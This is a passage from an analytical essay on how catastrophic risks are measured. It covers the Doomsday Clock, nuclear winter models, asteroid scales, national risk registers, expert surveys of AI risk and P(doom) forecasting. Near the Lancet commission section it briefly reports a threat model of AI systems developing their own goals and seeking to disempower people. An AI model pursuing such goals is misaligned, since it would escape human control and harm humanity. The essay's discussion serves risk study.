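Midnight on the Doomsday Clock has no fixed meaning. It originally stood for nuclear war. WRTV's *Doomsday clock now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) defines it as the point at which humans have made the Earth uninhabitable, while The Daily Beast's *Doomsday Clock Inches Closer to Midnight Than Ever Before* (2026) describes it as a point of extreme danger, not an actual apocalypse. Rachel Bronson, a former director of the Bulletin, has admitted that "before" and "after" midnight are much harder to separate for climate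 change, whose effects may appear years after the damage has become irreversible.

The Clock does not define an event or a period, so nobody can check a setting such as seven minutes to midnight against what happens. Events can provide evidence for or against a numerical forecast. Suppose that in 1947 Rabinowitch had put the chance of nuclear war at 10% a year. If that figure had been right and had stayed constant, the chance of reaching 2026 without a nuclear war would have been 0.9<sup>79</sup>, or about 1 in 4,000, so the absence of one is strong evidence against it. If he had said 1% a year, the chance would have been about 45%, and the absence of a nuclear war would be only weak evidence against his figure.

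The Clock might still work as a ranking, with later times meaning greater danger. In Esquire Singapore's *The Truth Behind the Doomsday Clock*, a Bulletin representative says the organization gives its experts the very uncomfortable task of setting nuance aside and saying whether things are getting better or worse. A well-informed panel can probably answer that from one year to the next. Comparisons across decades are much weaker, because one editor originally set the Clock based on a single danger, and a board now sets it based on several. Adding climate change to the list could move the hand closer to midnight even if no danger had grown.

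The Clock also stayed at seven minutes to midnight throughout the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the most dangerous episode of the Cold War, and Rabinowitch moved it back to twelve minutes the next year. Popular Science's *What the heck is the Doomsday Clock* explains that it does not track day-to-day threats. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the Bulletin again left the Clock unchanged. A representative told The Walrus, for its article *The Doomsday Clock*, that this was because the board had already allowed for the rising tension.

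Critics see these warnings as advocacy that uses the authority of science. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), dismissed the Clock as a propaganda stunt that tracks no objective measure of nuclear security. An Associated Press report in Newsday (2026) calls the Bulletin a "science-oriented advocacy group", which seems fair because the Bulletin ends its announcement by telling citizens to pressure their leaders.

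The Bulletin defends the Clock as a symbol, meant to remind people that they can still control the dangers they have created. Its representative told Esquire Singapore that the Clock is simple and blunt, and so gives people something to talk about when the science would put them off. This is a good answer to the complaint that the seconds aren't real. But the Bulletin also calls the Clock a "universally recognized indicator" of the world's vulnerability, which implies that it tracks that vulnerability. Robert Rosner, a former chair of the board, compares it to a canary in a coal mine, but gas will kill a canary whatever the miners believe, while the Clock's setting depends entirely on what the board believes.

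### From Martian dust to burning cities

The warning about nuclear winter rested on a physical model. Carl Sagan, an astronomer at Cornell University, traced the idea to Mars in *Nuclear Winter* (Sagan, 1983), an article for the American Sunday magazine *Parade*. When the space probe Mariner 9 reached Mars in 1971, a dust storm covered the planet. The probe's instruments showed that the dusty air was warm while the ground below was unusually cold. Sagan and his colleagues James Pollack and Brian Toon used the same physics to calculate how far volcanic dust should lower the Earth's temperature. Their answers, usually a fraction of a degree, agreed well with measurements.

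In 1982 the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that a nuclear war would produce enormous amounts of smoke. Richard Turco, who had long studied the effects of nuclear weapons, and Thomas Ackerman joined Sagan's group, and the five became known as TTAPS, after their initials.

"Nuclear Winter: Global Consequences of Multiple Nuclear Explosions" (1983) modeled several dozen hypothetical nuclear wars. In the main scenario, the United States and the Soviet Union exploded 5,000 megatons, well over a third of their arsenals, and a fifth of that hit cities and industry. Ground-level explosions, such as those aimed at missile silos, would throw up more than 100,000 tons of fine dust per megaton. Explosions above cities would start fires, and burning buildings, oil and plastics would give off sooty smoke.

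Hot air would carry the smoke several kilometres up, where soot would absorb sunlight, warming the air around it and leaving the ground colder. Air normally mixes because the ground heats it from below, so a warm layer on top would slow the mixing and help keep the smoke aloft. Within one or two weeks, smoke and dust would encircle the Earth.

Physicists describe how much light such a cloud stops by its optical depth, τ. With the sun overhead, the share of direct sunlight that passes through is e<sup>−τ</sup>. At an optical depth of 2:

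e<sup>−2</sup> ≈ 0.14

*Nuclear winter*, a paper in *Science* by Carl Sagan and four colleagues, calculated that only 100 megatons exploded over major cities could push the average optical depth above 2 for weeks and keep land below freezing for months. At an optical depth of 2, about 14% of direct sunlight reaches the ground. In many of the larger simulated wars, total light fell to a few per cent of normal and land temperatures to between −15 and −25°C. Sagan gave readers of *Parade* the −25°C figure and told them that it would be too dark for plants to grow, that virtually all crops and farm animals in the Northern Hemisphere would die, and that most human survivors would starve.

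The TTAPS scientists used a model to calculate the darkness and cold, but they predicted famine by judging what such weather would do to farms and societies. Their climate model was very simple. It was one-dimensional, meaning that it followed changes with height but not from place to place, and it treated land and ocean separately. It therefore left out the winds that would carry warmth from the sea to the continents. It also used average sunlight for the year, so it could not show how the effects of a war in July would differ from those of a war in January. The scientists called their results "necessarily imprecise".

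### Sagan goes public

Nearly 100 scientists examined the findings at a closed meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in April 1983. The researchers announced them at a conference in Washington on 31 October, around the time of Sagan's article in *Parade*, but the paper in *Science* did not appear until 23 December. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985), a critical account of the publicity, quotes one of the people behind it as saying it was lucky that reporters were returning from the American invasion of Grenada, where the military had restricted their access, and needed something else to write about.

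The researchers released their conclusions more than seven weeks before the paper, which gave other scientists little chance to respond while the story was fresh. But an unusually large number of reviewers, nearly a hundred, had examined the paper.

In a third publication, *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, Sagan (1983) wrote that apocalyptic predictions require "higher standards of evidence" than other claims. He then argued that governments should cut the world's arsenals below the level that could cause a climatic catastrophe, which he put at 500 to 2,000 warheads. The two superpowers had about 18,000 strategic warheads at the time, so even the higher limit meant giving up almost nine in ten.

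Carl Sagan told *Parade*'s readers that his team might have missed something important and that the effects of nuclear war might be more modest than they had calculated. But he thought further unpleasant surprises were more likely, because scientists had earlier underestimated fallout and overlooked damage to the ozone layer. He also wrote of a "real possibility" of human extinction. The temperature calculations could not establish this, particularly because he expected milder effects in the Southern Hemisphere.

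Edward Teller, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory and a strong supporter of American nuclear superiority, called Sagan a "propagandizer". Ross (2025) points out in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that Teller did not deny that the climate might cool, but argued that there were too many uncertainties to know. *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016), a hostile blog post, quotes a harsher critic, George Rathjens of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who considered nuclear winter the worst misrepresentation of science to the public that he could remember. Sagan had thanked both Rathjens and Teller for discussing or reviewing drafts of his policy article.

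### Nuclear autumn and the Kuwait fires

Researchers soon replaced the one-dimensional model with three-dimensional ones. In *Nuclear Winter Reappraised* (1986), the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider reported that warmth from the oceans and the removal of smoke by rain would make the cooling weaker and shorter. They compared the change to a sudden autumn rather than a winter and judged the chance of a global apocalypse to be vanishingly small, but they still expected serious harm to farming. The newspaper article *The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'* (Seitz, 1986) opens with Sagan's sentence about higher standards of evidence and declares the whole theory discredited.

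The TTAPS group disagreed. In 1990, *Climate and Smoke*, by Turco, Toon and colleagues, estimated that a full-scale nuclear war in midsummer would cool land in the northern mid-latitudes by 10 to 20°C on average and by up to 35°C in places. The paper reported that the predicted effects had changed relatively little because corrections to the original model had largely cancelled out. Cities contained less fuel than the group had thought, with estimates for some materials, such as construction timber, falling by half or more. But the group now expected each ton of fuel to produce five or six times as much soot, and rain to wash out less of it. Because the prediction held only through large errors offsetting each other, it was less secure than it would have been if the original inputs had proved accurate.

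The Kuwait oil fires of 1991 were a partial test of the nuclear winter theory. When Iraq threatened in January to burn Kuwait's oil wells, Sagan and Turco warned that the smoke might rise high enough to disrupt the Asian monsoon. Iraqi troops set more than 600 wells on fire. The sky over the Gulf turned black at midday and temperatures there dropped by several degrees, but little smoke reached the upper atmosphere and the wider disaster did not occur. Sagan later listed the forecast among his mistakes in *The Demon-Haunted World* (1995).

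The failed prediction did not refute the theory of nuclear winter, because oil wells that burn separately for months differ from a city that burns in a day. But it showed that leading nuclear winter researchers could be wrong about how high smoke would rise, which the whole theory depends on.

### The dispute over smoke

By 1994 research had almost stopped. It resumed in 2007, when a group including Toon and the climate scientist Alan Robock modelled a war between India and Pakistan. *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024), a review from Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, reports that in the model, bombs with a total yield of little more than one megaton cooled the world by 1.25°C for several years and reduced rain and snow by 10%. For a large war between the United States and Russia, the group calculated a global temperature drop of 7 to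 8°C. This cooling was milder than the original forecast for the first months, but it lasted for years because in newer models smoke that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, stays there much longer.

In 2018 a team at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory ran a published India–Pakistan scenario on the same climate model as an earlier study and found no nuclear winter. The earlier study had put the greatest cooling at 1.6°C. The results differed because the Los Alamos team simulated a fire that put much less smoke at high altitude. Robock and two colleagues replied that this fire was not typical of the mass fires likely in densely populated Indian and Pakistani cities. A third team, at Livermore, then calculated that smoke would rise higher than the Los Alamos team had thought, but that the cooling would end sooner than Robock's group had thought.

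Ross, writing in the magazine *Arms Control Today*, attributes much of this disagreement to institutions. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies have mostly predicted severe effects, while those at the weapons laboratories, which benefit from spending on nuclear arms, have mostly doubted them. The pattern is real, although the Livermore result doesn't fit it neatly. But a study's funding is not evidence of how a modern city would burn, and some of the studies that predict severe cooling also had sponsors with an interest in the issue, such as Swedish Physicians against Nuclear Weapons.

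The highest estimates of deaths also depend on how much soot reaches the upper atmosphere. In *Global Food Insecurity and Famine* (2022), Xia and colleagues used models of climate, crops and fisheries to estimate how much food would be left after a range of possible soot amounts. They estimated that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. Both figures are far above 10% of the world's population, the usual threshold for a global catastrophe, but well short of extinction. They assume that the soot reaches the upper atmosphere, so a reader who accepts the smaller fire in the Los Alamos study has no reason to accept them.

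Congress asked the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, to review the environmental effects of nuclear war. Their report, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), traces the chain from the choice of targets through fire, smoke, climate and crops to society, and concludes that uncertainty accumulates at every step. The committee considered the gaps in knowledge especially large for urban fires and human behaviour. It found that many earlier studies had assumed far more warheads than countries now have, and suggested that new work start with wars involving 2,000, 400, 150 and one warhead. It ran no models and did not estimate the climate effects of these wars. At the launch, the Academies asked researchers to focus less on extreme cases, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*.

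According to Ross, existing studies agree that a large amount of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the whole planet substantially. They disagree about whether burning cities would put it there. After four decades, the severity of nuclear winter is still deeply uncertain, and nobody can settle it by experiment. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027 on the effects of nuclear war.

### The Day After

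Three weeks after the Washington conference, on 20 November 1983, the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas City and the surrounding towns. About 100 million people watched it. Both supporters and opponents of Ronald Reagan's arms policy expected it to change minds.

William Adams and colleagues at George Washington University polled Americans before and after the broadcast and found very little change in their opinions on arms policy. Weeks of publicity had preceded the film, though, so some people may have changed their views before the first poll. Other researchers, including the psychologists Janet Schofield and Mark Pavelchak, found that the film did lead viewers to think more about nuclear war. People chose whether to watch, so any comparison of viewers with non-viewers partly reflects who was already worried.

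President Reagan saw the film in advance and wrote in his diary that it had left him greatly depressed. But he concluded that the country needed a deterrent and had to make sure that a nuclear war never happened, which was already his policy.

### What the warnings did to policy

Congress held hearings on nuclear winter in 1984 and 1985 and ordered the Defense Department to report on it. The department replied that the possible effects on climate only strengthened the case for preventing nuclear war, and that the United States must not relax its deterrence in the hope that fear of these effects would restrain the Soviet Union.

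Other politicians treated the theory similarly. Scouras and colleagues, drawing on histories by Lawrence Badash and Paul Rubinson, write that Reagan cited nuclear winter to support his planned missile defences, while the Soviet government cited it to argue against American ideas of a limited nuclear war. A specialist on Soviet affairs told Congress there was no public sign that nuclear winter had influenced Soviet strategy.

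The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to deep cuts in their arsenals in the years that followed, and some scientists partly credit nuclear winter. Mikhail Gorbachev said in an interview in 2000 that the models had been a great stimulus to act. His testimony deserves some weight, but he was speaking in hindsight, and he also had strong economic and political reasons for his decisions. Scouras and colleagues found no definitive evidence that nuclear winter significantly affected the cuts, and consider it speculative to call it a major cause of the end of the Cold War.

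### Can a failed prediction be useful?

In 1960 the scientist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted a curve to the growth of the world's population. The curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Researchers met in Vienna to mark the date and discuss whether warnings of catastrophe help prevent it. *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* (2026), an *Economist* report on the meeting republished by the Hindustan Times, concludes that a warning can prompt useful action if it shows a credible harm and a way to prevent it. It also cautions that a frightening prediction may advertise a technology's power, as some people suspect AI companies' warnings do.

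Warnings about acid rain and the ozone layer meet both conditions. Scientists could point to damage that was already growing, and governments could reduce the pollution that caused it. Von Foerster's paper is a weaker example. He was not entirely serious, and chose the date partly because it was his birthday. The article also gives no evidence that his paper helped to slow population growth.

A forecast that fails because people acted on it is different from one that was simply wrong. The participants in Vienna said the pandemic models that inspired lockdowns helped prevent the deaths those models predicted. The forecast that smoke over Kuwait would reach the stratosphere was a mistake about physics, because nobody prevented the smoke from rising that high. The main prediction of nuclear winter belongs in neither group, because it describes the effects of a nuclear war that has not happened.

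Sagan's defenders can argue that an uncertain warning was worth giving because the possible harm was enormous and the arsenals already existed. He asked his readers whether, with billions of lives at stake, it was more cautious to assume that the truth was better than the calculation or worse. But if large arsenals were preventing a war, as the Defense Department believed, his proposal to cut them by nine-tenths might have made one more likely. Scouras and colleagues list the impracticality of such proposals among the reasons governments lost interest.

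His critics conclude that overstatement makes people trust scientists less. Rathjens and others did lose confidence in the nuclear winter researchers, and Scouras and colleagues think that mixing science with politics contributed to the decline in interest. But they give more weight to the end of the Cold War, which would have reduced interest in any study of nuclear war, however carefully it was presented.

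The overstatement was also unnecessary, because even a summer 10 to 20°C colder than normal, as Sagan and his colleagues estimated in 1990, would destroy harvests across much of the Northern Hemisphere. Sagan could have given the public the whole range of temperatures, explained that the model left out the warming effect of the oceans, and not mentioned extinction.

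## How governments and expert commissions score severity

Asteroid impacts are easier to score for severity than nuclear winters, because the physics is simpler and astronomers can track an asteroid before it hits. They rate the danger on the Torino scale, which the planetary scientist Richard Binzel devised and a conference in Turin adopted in 1999.

### The Torino scale and asteroid 2024 YR4

The Torino scale runs from 0 to 10 and combines the chance that an object will hit the Earth in the next hundred years with the energy it would release. Level 0 means the object has effectively no chance of hitting, or is so small that it would burn up in the atmosphere. Level 3 means there is at least a 1% chance of a collision that could cause local destruction. Levels 8, 9 and 10 all mean a collision is certain, and differ only in the energy released. A level 8 collision would cause local destruction,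 a level 9 collision would devastate a region, and a level 10 collision would cause a climatic catastrophe that could threaten civilisation.

Astronomers using a telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. They estimated from its brightness that it was 40 to 90 metres across and calculated that it might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. By late January 2025 the chance of impact had passed 1%, which put the asteroid at level 3 on the Torino scale, and the International Asteroid Warning Network issued a formal notice. NASA's estimate peaked at 3.1% on 18 February, fell to about 0.3% within days, and was 0.004% by 24 February, which returned the asteroid to level 0. Only one asteroid, Apophis, has ever been rated above level 3, and it also turned out to be harmless.

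It is normal for such a forecast to triple and then collapse, though the changes can look like a series of mistakes. Suppose astronomers know only that an asteroid will cross a strip of space a million kilometres long, with every point equally likely, and that the Earth, about 12,700 kilometres wide, lies somewhere in the strip. New observations then shorten the strip to 400,000 kilometres, and the Earth is still in it.

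12,700 / 1,000,000 ≈ 1.3%

12,700 / 400,000 ≈ 3.2%

The probability has risen although nothing about the asteroid has changed. When further observations shorten the strip again, the Earth will probably fall outside it, and the probability will then drop to almost zero. About 97 in 100 correct 3% warnings should end this way.

Physicists can also calculate an asteroid's energy, which is half its mass times the square of its speed. A 60-metre rock with a density of 2.6 tonnes per cubic metre and a speed of 17 kilometres a second would release about 10 megatons, enough to destroy a city. The early uncertainty about size mattered a great deal because mass grows with the cube of the diameter, so a 90-metre asteroid has more than eleven times the energy of a 40-metre one.

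Astronomers could score 2024 YR4 because they know the law of gravity that governs its path, could observe it again every clear night, and could calculate its impact energy from a few measurable properties. The asteroid also couldn't react to the forecast, as a hostile government or a technology company might. However, the Torino scale measures the severity of an impact only by its energy, so it gives the same score to open ocean and to crowded cities in South Asia, both of which 2024 YR4 might have hit. The scale's top level also has no upper limit. A certain impact by an asteroid a little over a kilometre wide would score 10, the same as one by the ten-kilometre object that helped to kill the dinosaurs.

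### The British National Risk Register

Governments have to compare very different kinds of danger. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of an internal assessment of the most serious risks to the country. It contains 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios, including floods, pandemics, power cuts and terrorist attacks, and officials place them on a grid of likelihood against impact.

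Officials begin by writing a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines this as the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. In evidence published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), officials explain that the scenario must be based on suitable information, such as intelligence reports, accurate data or historical precedent. They use a worst case for every risk to avoid comparing the mildest version of one with the harshest version of another.

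This method works well for river floods but badly for an event without precedent. Officials who follow it also leave out unlikely extremes such as human extinction, which may therefore never be scored.

The likelihood scale has five bands, ranging from a chance below 0.2% to one above 25%. Officials assess likelihood over five years for accidents and natural hazards, but over two years for malicious acts, because malicious threats change faster. Impact also has five levels: minor, limited, moderate, significant and catastrophic. Officials consider harm to human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, the international order and the environment, and the worst of the seven determines the score.

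The present rule improves on an older one. In 2015, according to the UK Government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies*, officials scored five kinds of harm from 0 to 5 and took the mean. An event that scored 5 for deaths and 1 for everything else would have had an overall impact score of 1.8, compared with 5 under the present rule.

The two lowest severity levels in the UK's National Risk Register end at 8 and 40 deaths. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that a moderate event in the 2026 edition kills up to 200 people, injures up to 400 and costs hundreds of millions of pounds. ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security*, which covers an earlier edition, reports that a catastrophic event kills more than 1,000 people and costs tens of billions of pounds. A significant event, the level between these two,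 therefore kills between 200 and 1,000 people.

The catastrophic level, 5, has no upper limit, so an accident that killed 1,500 people in Britain would get the same score as an event that killed everybody on Earth. The lower levels rise in fivefold steps, and at that rate the scale would need ten more levels to reach 8 billion deaths. The lack of a limit already affects risks that officials do score. In 2026 they raised the impact score for a failure of the drinking water supply to 5, the same as for a pandemic in which half the population falls ill. The 2023 edition's pandemic scenario allowed for up to 840,000 deaths.

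The government can reasonably answer that the register is for people who plan emergency services. Many disasters have similar consequences, so the government maintains stockpiles and response teams that can help with any of them. A hospital manager gains little from knowing whether a disaster far beyond the hospital's capacity will kill a million people or a billion. This defence is weaker when a minister uses the grid to decide which disasters to prevent, because preventing some level 5 events is worth much more than preventing others.

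The British government classes AI, like climate change and antimicrobial resistance, as a chronic risk, meaning a continuous challenge that erodes the economy, security or way of life over many years. It assesses chronic risks by a separate method and does not put AI itself on the grid. The officials responsible for each acute risk, such as a cyber attack, must also show how AI could make it worse. The chronic category suits job losses or the slow spread of false information much better than an abrupt loss of control over an AI system, which would be an acute event. Campaigners have lobbied to change how the government assesses such risks.

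### What RAND could quantify for Congress

In the United States, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 required the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess existential risks over the next 30 years. Congress wanted separate estimates of each threat's likelihood and consequences, where credible estimates were possible. The department commissioned RAND to carry out the work. The resulting *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) covers asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, severe pandemics, nuclear war, rapid climate change and AI.

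The estimates are more reliable where the records are better. Geologists have dated craters and layers of volcanic ash, so the RAND team could estimate how often asteroids and supervolcanoes cause great destruction. It had no comparable basis for estimating the probability of nuclear war, which depends on the decisions of a few leaders. For AI, the team relied mainly on qualitative judgement, and it stressed that AI could worsen other dangers, including nuclear war and pandemics. It concluded that the risks from human activity were growing, or likely to grow in the coming decade, while those from asteroids and volcanoes were not.

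The RAND assessment was therefore most precise about the threats that were changing least. Ranking the six threats only by their best-supported numbers would give too much attention to the natural ones. RAND avoided this by describing how each risk was changing as well as how large it was, but knowing whether a risk is rising or falling does little to help an official divide a budget.

### A panel of experts on 24 AI risks

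When records are missing, researchers can ask specialists. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to compare 24 AI risks, from biased decisions to new weapons. They used the Delphi method, in which panellists answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland led the study, which ran for three rounds in late 2025.

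In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts took each risk in their own field and divided probability among five levels of harm between 2025 and 2030, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). They had to consider ten areas of harm, including injury, financial loss, privacy and democratic norms. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of damage, or civilisation-scale damage to society, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy.

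These were the five most severe risks if governments and companies take no extra precautions:

| Risk | Mean severity, 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

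The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. They expected practical, cost-effective precautions to reduce every risk, but still put five above 10%, including environmental harm and inequality.

The study's two thresholds for a catastrophe, a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, represent very different levels of harm. Treating them as equal values each life at $100,000, but American regulators use a figure of more than $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At $10 million a life, a $100 billion loss is equivalent to 10,000 deaths, a hundredth of the study's death threshold. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005 and killed fewer than 2,000 people. It would count as a catastrophe on this scale, although it is not generally seen as a threat to civilisation. The usual threshold for a global catastrophe,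 the death of a tenth of humanity, is about 800 times the study's million deaths.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not be equivalent, and that a permanent authoritarian regime might belong with 100 million deaths rather than one million. They also accept that small changes to the thresholds could move a risk across the 10% line, and that experts may have focused on whichever harm was easiest to picture. Experts who agreed on 20% may therefore have been imagining quite different events.

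News coverage soon left out the qualifications. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported that the experts saw a 20% chance of AI acquiring dangerous abilities with weapons or doing harm that "could kill millions". The experts' figure also covered financial losses and damage to institutions, and the study does not show how much of it they assigned to deaths. The separate figures also do not show that catastrophe is nearly certain. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%, but Saeri and colleagues warn that the risks are probably correlated and that they did not ask the experts for the combined probability.

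Ranking by mean severity also has the problem that it treats the step from level 4 to level 5 as no larger than the step from 1 to 2. Suppose one risk is certain to cause level 4 harm, such as 200,000 deaths. Another has a one-in-four chance of killing everybody, which is level 5, and otherwise does negligible harm. The first risk has the higher mean severity, even though the second has a far higher expected number of deaths.

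1 × 4 = 4

¼ × 5 + ¾ × 1 = 2

The risk with a one-in-four chance of ending humanity scores half as much as the other risk. The study separately reports the chance of catastrophe, which is a better guide to extreme outcomes. On that measure, concentration of power ranks above competition between developers, despite having a lower mean. But the measure doesn't distinguish a million deaths from 8 billion.

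Saeri and colleagues argue that under many risk management systems, a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years would be intolerable and require action. Whether they are right depends on which threshold for catastrophe the experts had in mind. Hardly any government would tolerate a 10% chance of a million deaths if it could prevent them. But several natural disasters since 2000 have each cost more than $100 billion, so the world already lives with a higher than 10% chance of a loss that large in five years.

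### Healthy years lost by 2100

The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health, a panel of 35 people convened by the medical journal, presented its findings in Berlin in October 2026. It instead used a single unit, which World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission* gives as the disability-adjusted life-year (DALY), a year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. For each threat, the commission estimated the losses between 2025 and 2100 in a plausible best case and a plausible worst case, and took the difference.

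That difference is meant to show how much harm policy could prevent, which is less than the total. UA.News' *AI and nuclear war could lead to the extinction of humanity* reports that limiting global warming to about 1.8°C instead of 4.4°C would save 1.89 billion healthy years. The figure leaves out the harm that 1.8°C of warming would still cause. A disaster that nobody could prevent or reduce would score zero, however terrible it was. This is sensible for a health minister choosing what to fund, but it makes the score a poor measure of severity.

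The commission sorted the threats into a pyramid. Nuclear conflict and the malicious use of AI are at the top, as the two threats that could cause human extinction by 2100. The next level has 15 threats that could each result in the loss of more than a billion healthy years of life, including smoking, air pollution, low education and naturally occurring pandemics. A wider set of risks and causes of ill health is below that.

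Healthy years lost would not, as a measure on its own, have put AI at the top. CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100* puts the loss from malicious AI at about 10.4 billion healthy years, roughly the same as for pandemics or obesity. Killing all 8 billion people alive, with an average of 40 healthy years left to each, would mean a loss of 320 billion healthy years. A 3% chance of that is an expected loss of 9.6 billion. Obesity can cause the same loss over 75 years without threatening the species. The commission ranked extinction higher only by giving it a separate tier.

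The two figures of about 10 billion are also based on very different evidence. Researchers have measured how many people are obese and how often obesity makes them ill. The AI figure is theoretical, as CNN notes, because no malicious use of AI has yet done harm on a global scale. The forecasters who worked with the commission also disagreed widely. The AI category covers more than malicious use. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* quotes the commission as including loss of control, in which AI systems develop goals of their own and seek to disempower people, which could happen without any malicious user.

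Counting lost years of healthy life has an advantage over counting deaths, because it includes depression, blindness and chronic pain. It also gives more weight to a child's death than to an old person's, which many people would accept and some would call unfair. Measuring harm in money captures none of this directly and gives most weight to places with expensive property.

### One danger under three units

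A hypothetical comparison of three risks over the next five years shows how much the choice of unit can matter. A software fault has a 20% chance of closing the world's banks for weeks, which would cost $1 trillion and kill nobody. An influenza pandemic has a 10% chance of killing 5 million people and costing $1 trillion. A modified virus has a 1-in-100,000 chance of escaping from a laboratory and killing everybody. The comparison counts all the world's property, worth $500 trillion, as lost in that last case because its owners would be dead.

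The last column of the table adds the people who would otherwise be born, using Bostrom's figure of 10<sup>16</sup> future lives.

| Danger | Expected cost | Expected deaths | Expected lives lost, including future people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank failure | $200 billion | 0 | 0 |
| Influenza | $100 billion | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Modified virus | $5 billion | 80,000 | 100 billion |

The modified virus ranks last when harm is measured in money, second when it is measured in deaths, and first by far when future people are counted. Its probability is the same in every column, so better forecasting would not resolve the disagreement between the rankings. On the British grid, all three risks would score 5 for impact if Britain suffered its share of the harm. The virus would rank below the other two because its likelihood falls in the lowest band, and officials might well exclude it as an unlikely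 extreme.

### The unit as an ethical choice

A good test of any severity scale is Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everybody. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war. Both wars score 5 on the British register and in the MIT study. Measured in deaths or healthy years lost, the second war is only about 1% worse than the first. The Lancet commission's pyramid separates the two wars but doesn't show how much worse the second is.

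Someone who gives no weight to people who may never exist, or who expects the future to contain more misery than happiness, can reject both Parfit's ranking and the last column of the table without making an arithmetic mistake. Others treat extinction as special without counting future lives. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argued in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that much of what people do now, from cancer research to raising children, would lose its point if nobody came after them. On that view, extinction would also be a loss to people alive now, but one that health economists can't easily measure.

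Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber studied public opinion in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). They recruited 2,507 people from the British public, the American public and British students. In the main experiment, participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everybody. Most ranked them in that order. The researchers then asked those who did whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third.

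Only about 23% chose the step to extinction as the greater loss. The others may have been counting only deaths, since the step to 80% kills four times as many people. The researchers randomly assigned other participants to different versions of the question. About 44% chose the step to extinction when the victims were zebras, and about 47% did when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them. The share was about half when the researchers told participants to remember the long-term consequences, and about three-quarters when the researchers told them that humanity would otherwise go on to a very good future.

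These results suggest that many people overlook the future when considering so many deaths. The last version tells participants that the future will be very good, which is one of the points in dispute, so the results don't show that the public would agree with Parfit after reflection. The experiment also used 80% where Parfit used 99%, so its final step adds 1.6 billion deaths, compared with 80 million in his. Some participants may have chosen that step only because of the extra deaths.

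The researchers also asked people already committed to reducing existential risk, and a large majority judged, without prompting, that the step to extinction was the greater loss. A panel drawn from that group would probably choose a different unit from a panel drawn from the public. Officials could report deaths, money and the prospect of recovery in separate columns, so that ministers would have to decide openly how much weight to give each.

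## How experts put a probability on extinction

Officials who agree on how to score a disaster's severity still need to estimate its probability. There is no past record from which to estimate the probability of extinction caused by AI, so they have to rely on people's judgments, which cover almost the whole possible range. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientists Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. Researchers nickname this chance "P(doom)".

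Individual opinions like these, or the estimate Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic has given publicly, reveal little about what specialists believe as a group. Researchers have tried to measure that with a forecasting tournament and large surveys.

### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, who had been unusually accurate in earlier contests on questions such as who would win a foreign election or what gold would cost. The other 89 were experts who worked on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill were supposed to produce forecasts that both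 groups could accept.

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, explained the procedure in a podcast interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up of either superforecasters or experts, and could revise their forecasts after discussion. In the third stage, the organisers merged teams from the two groups. In the fourth, each team read the other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. Participants had to explain their forecasts at every stage, and wrote more than five million words in total.

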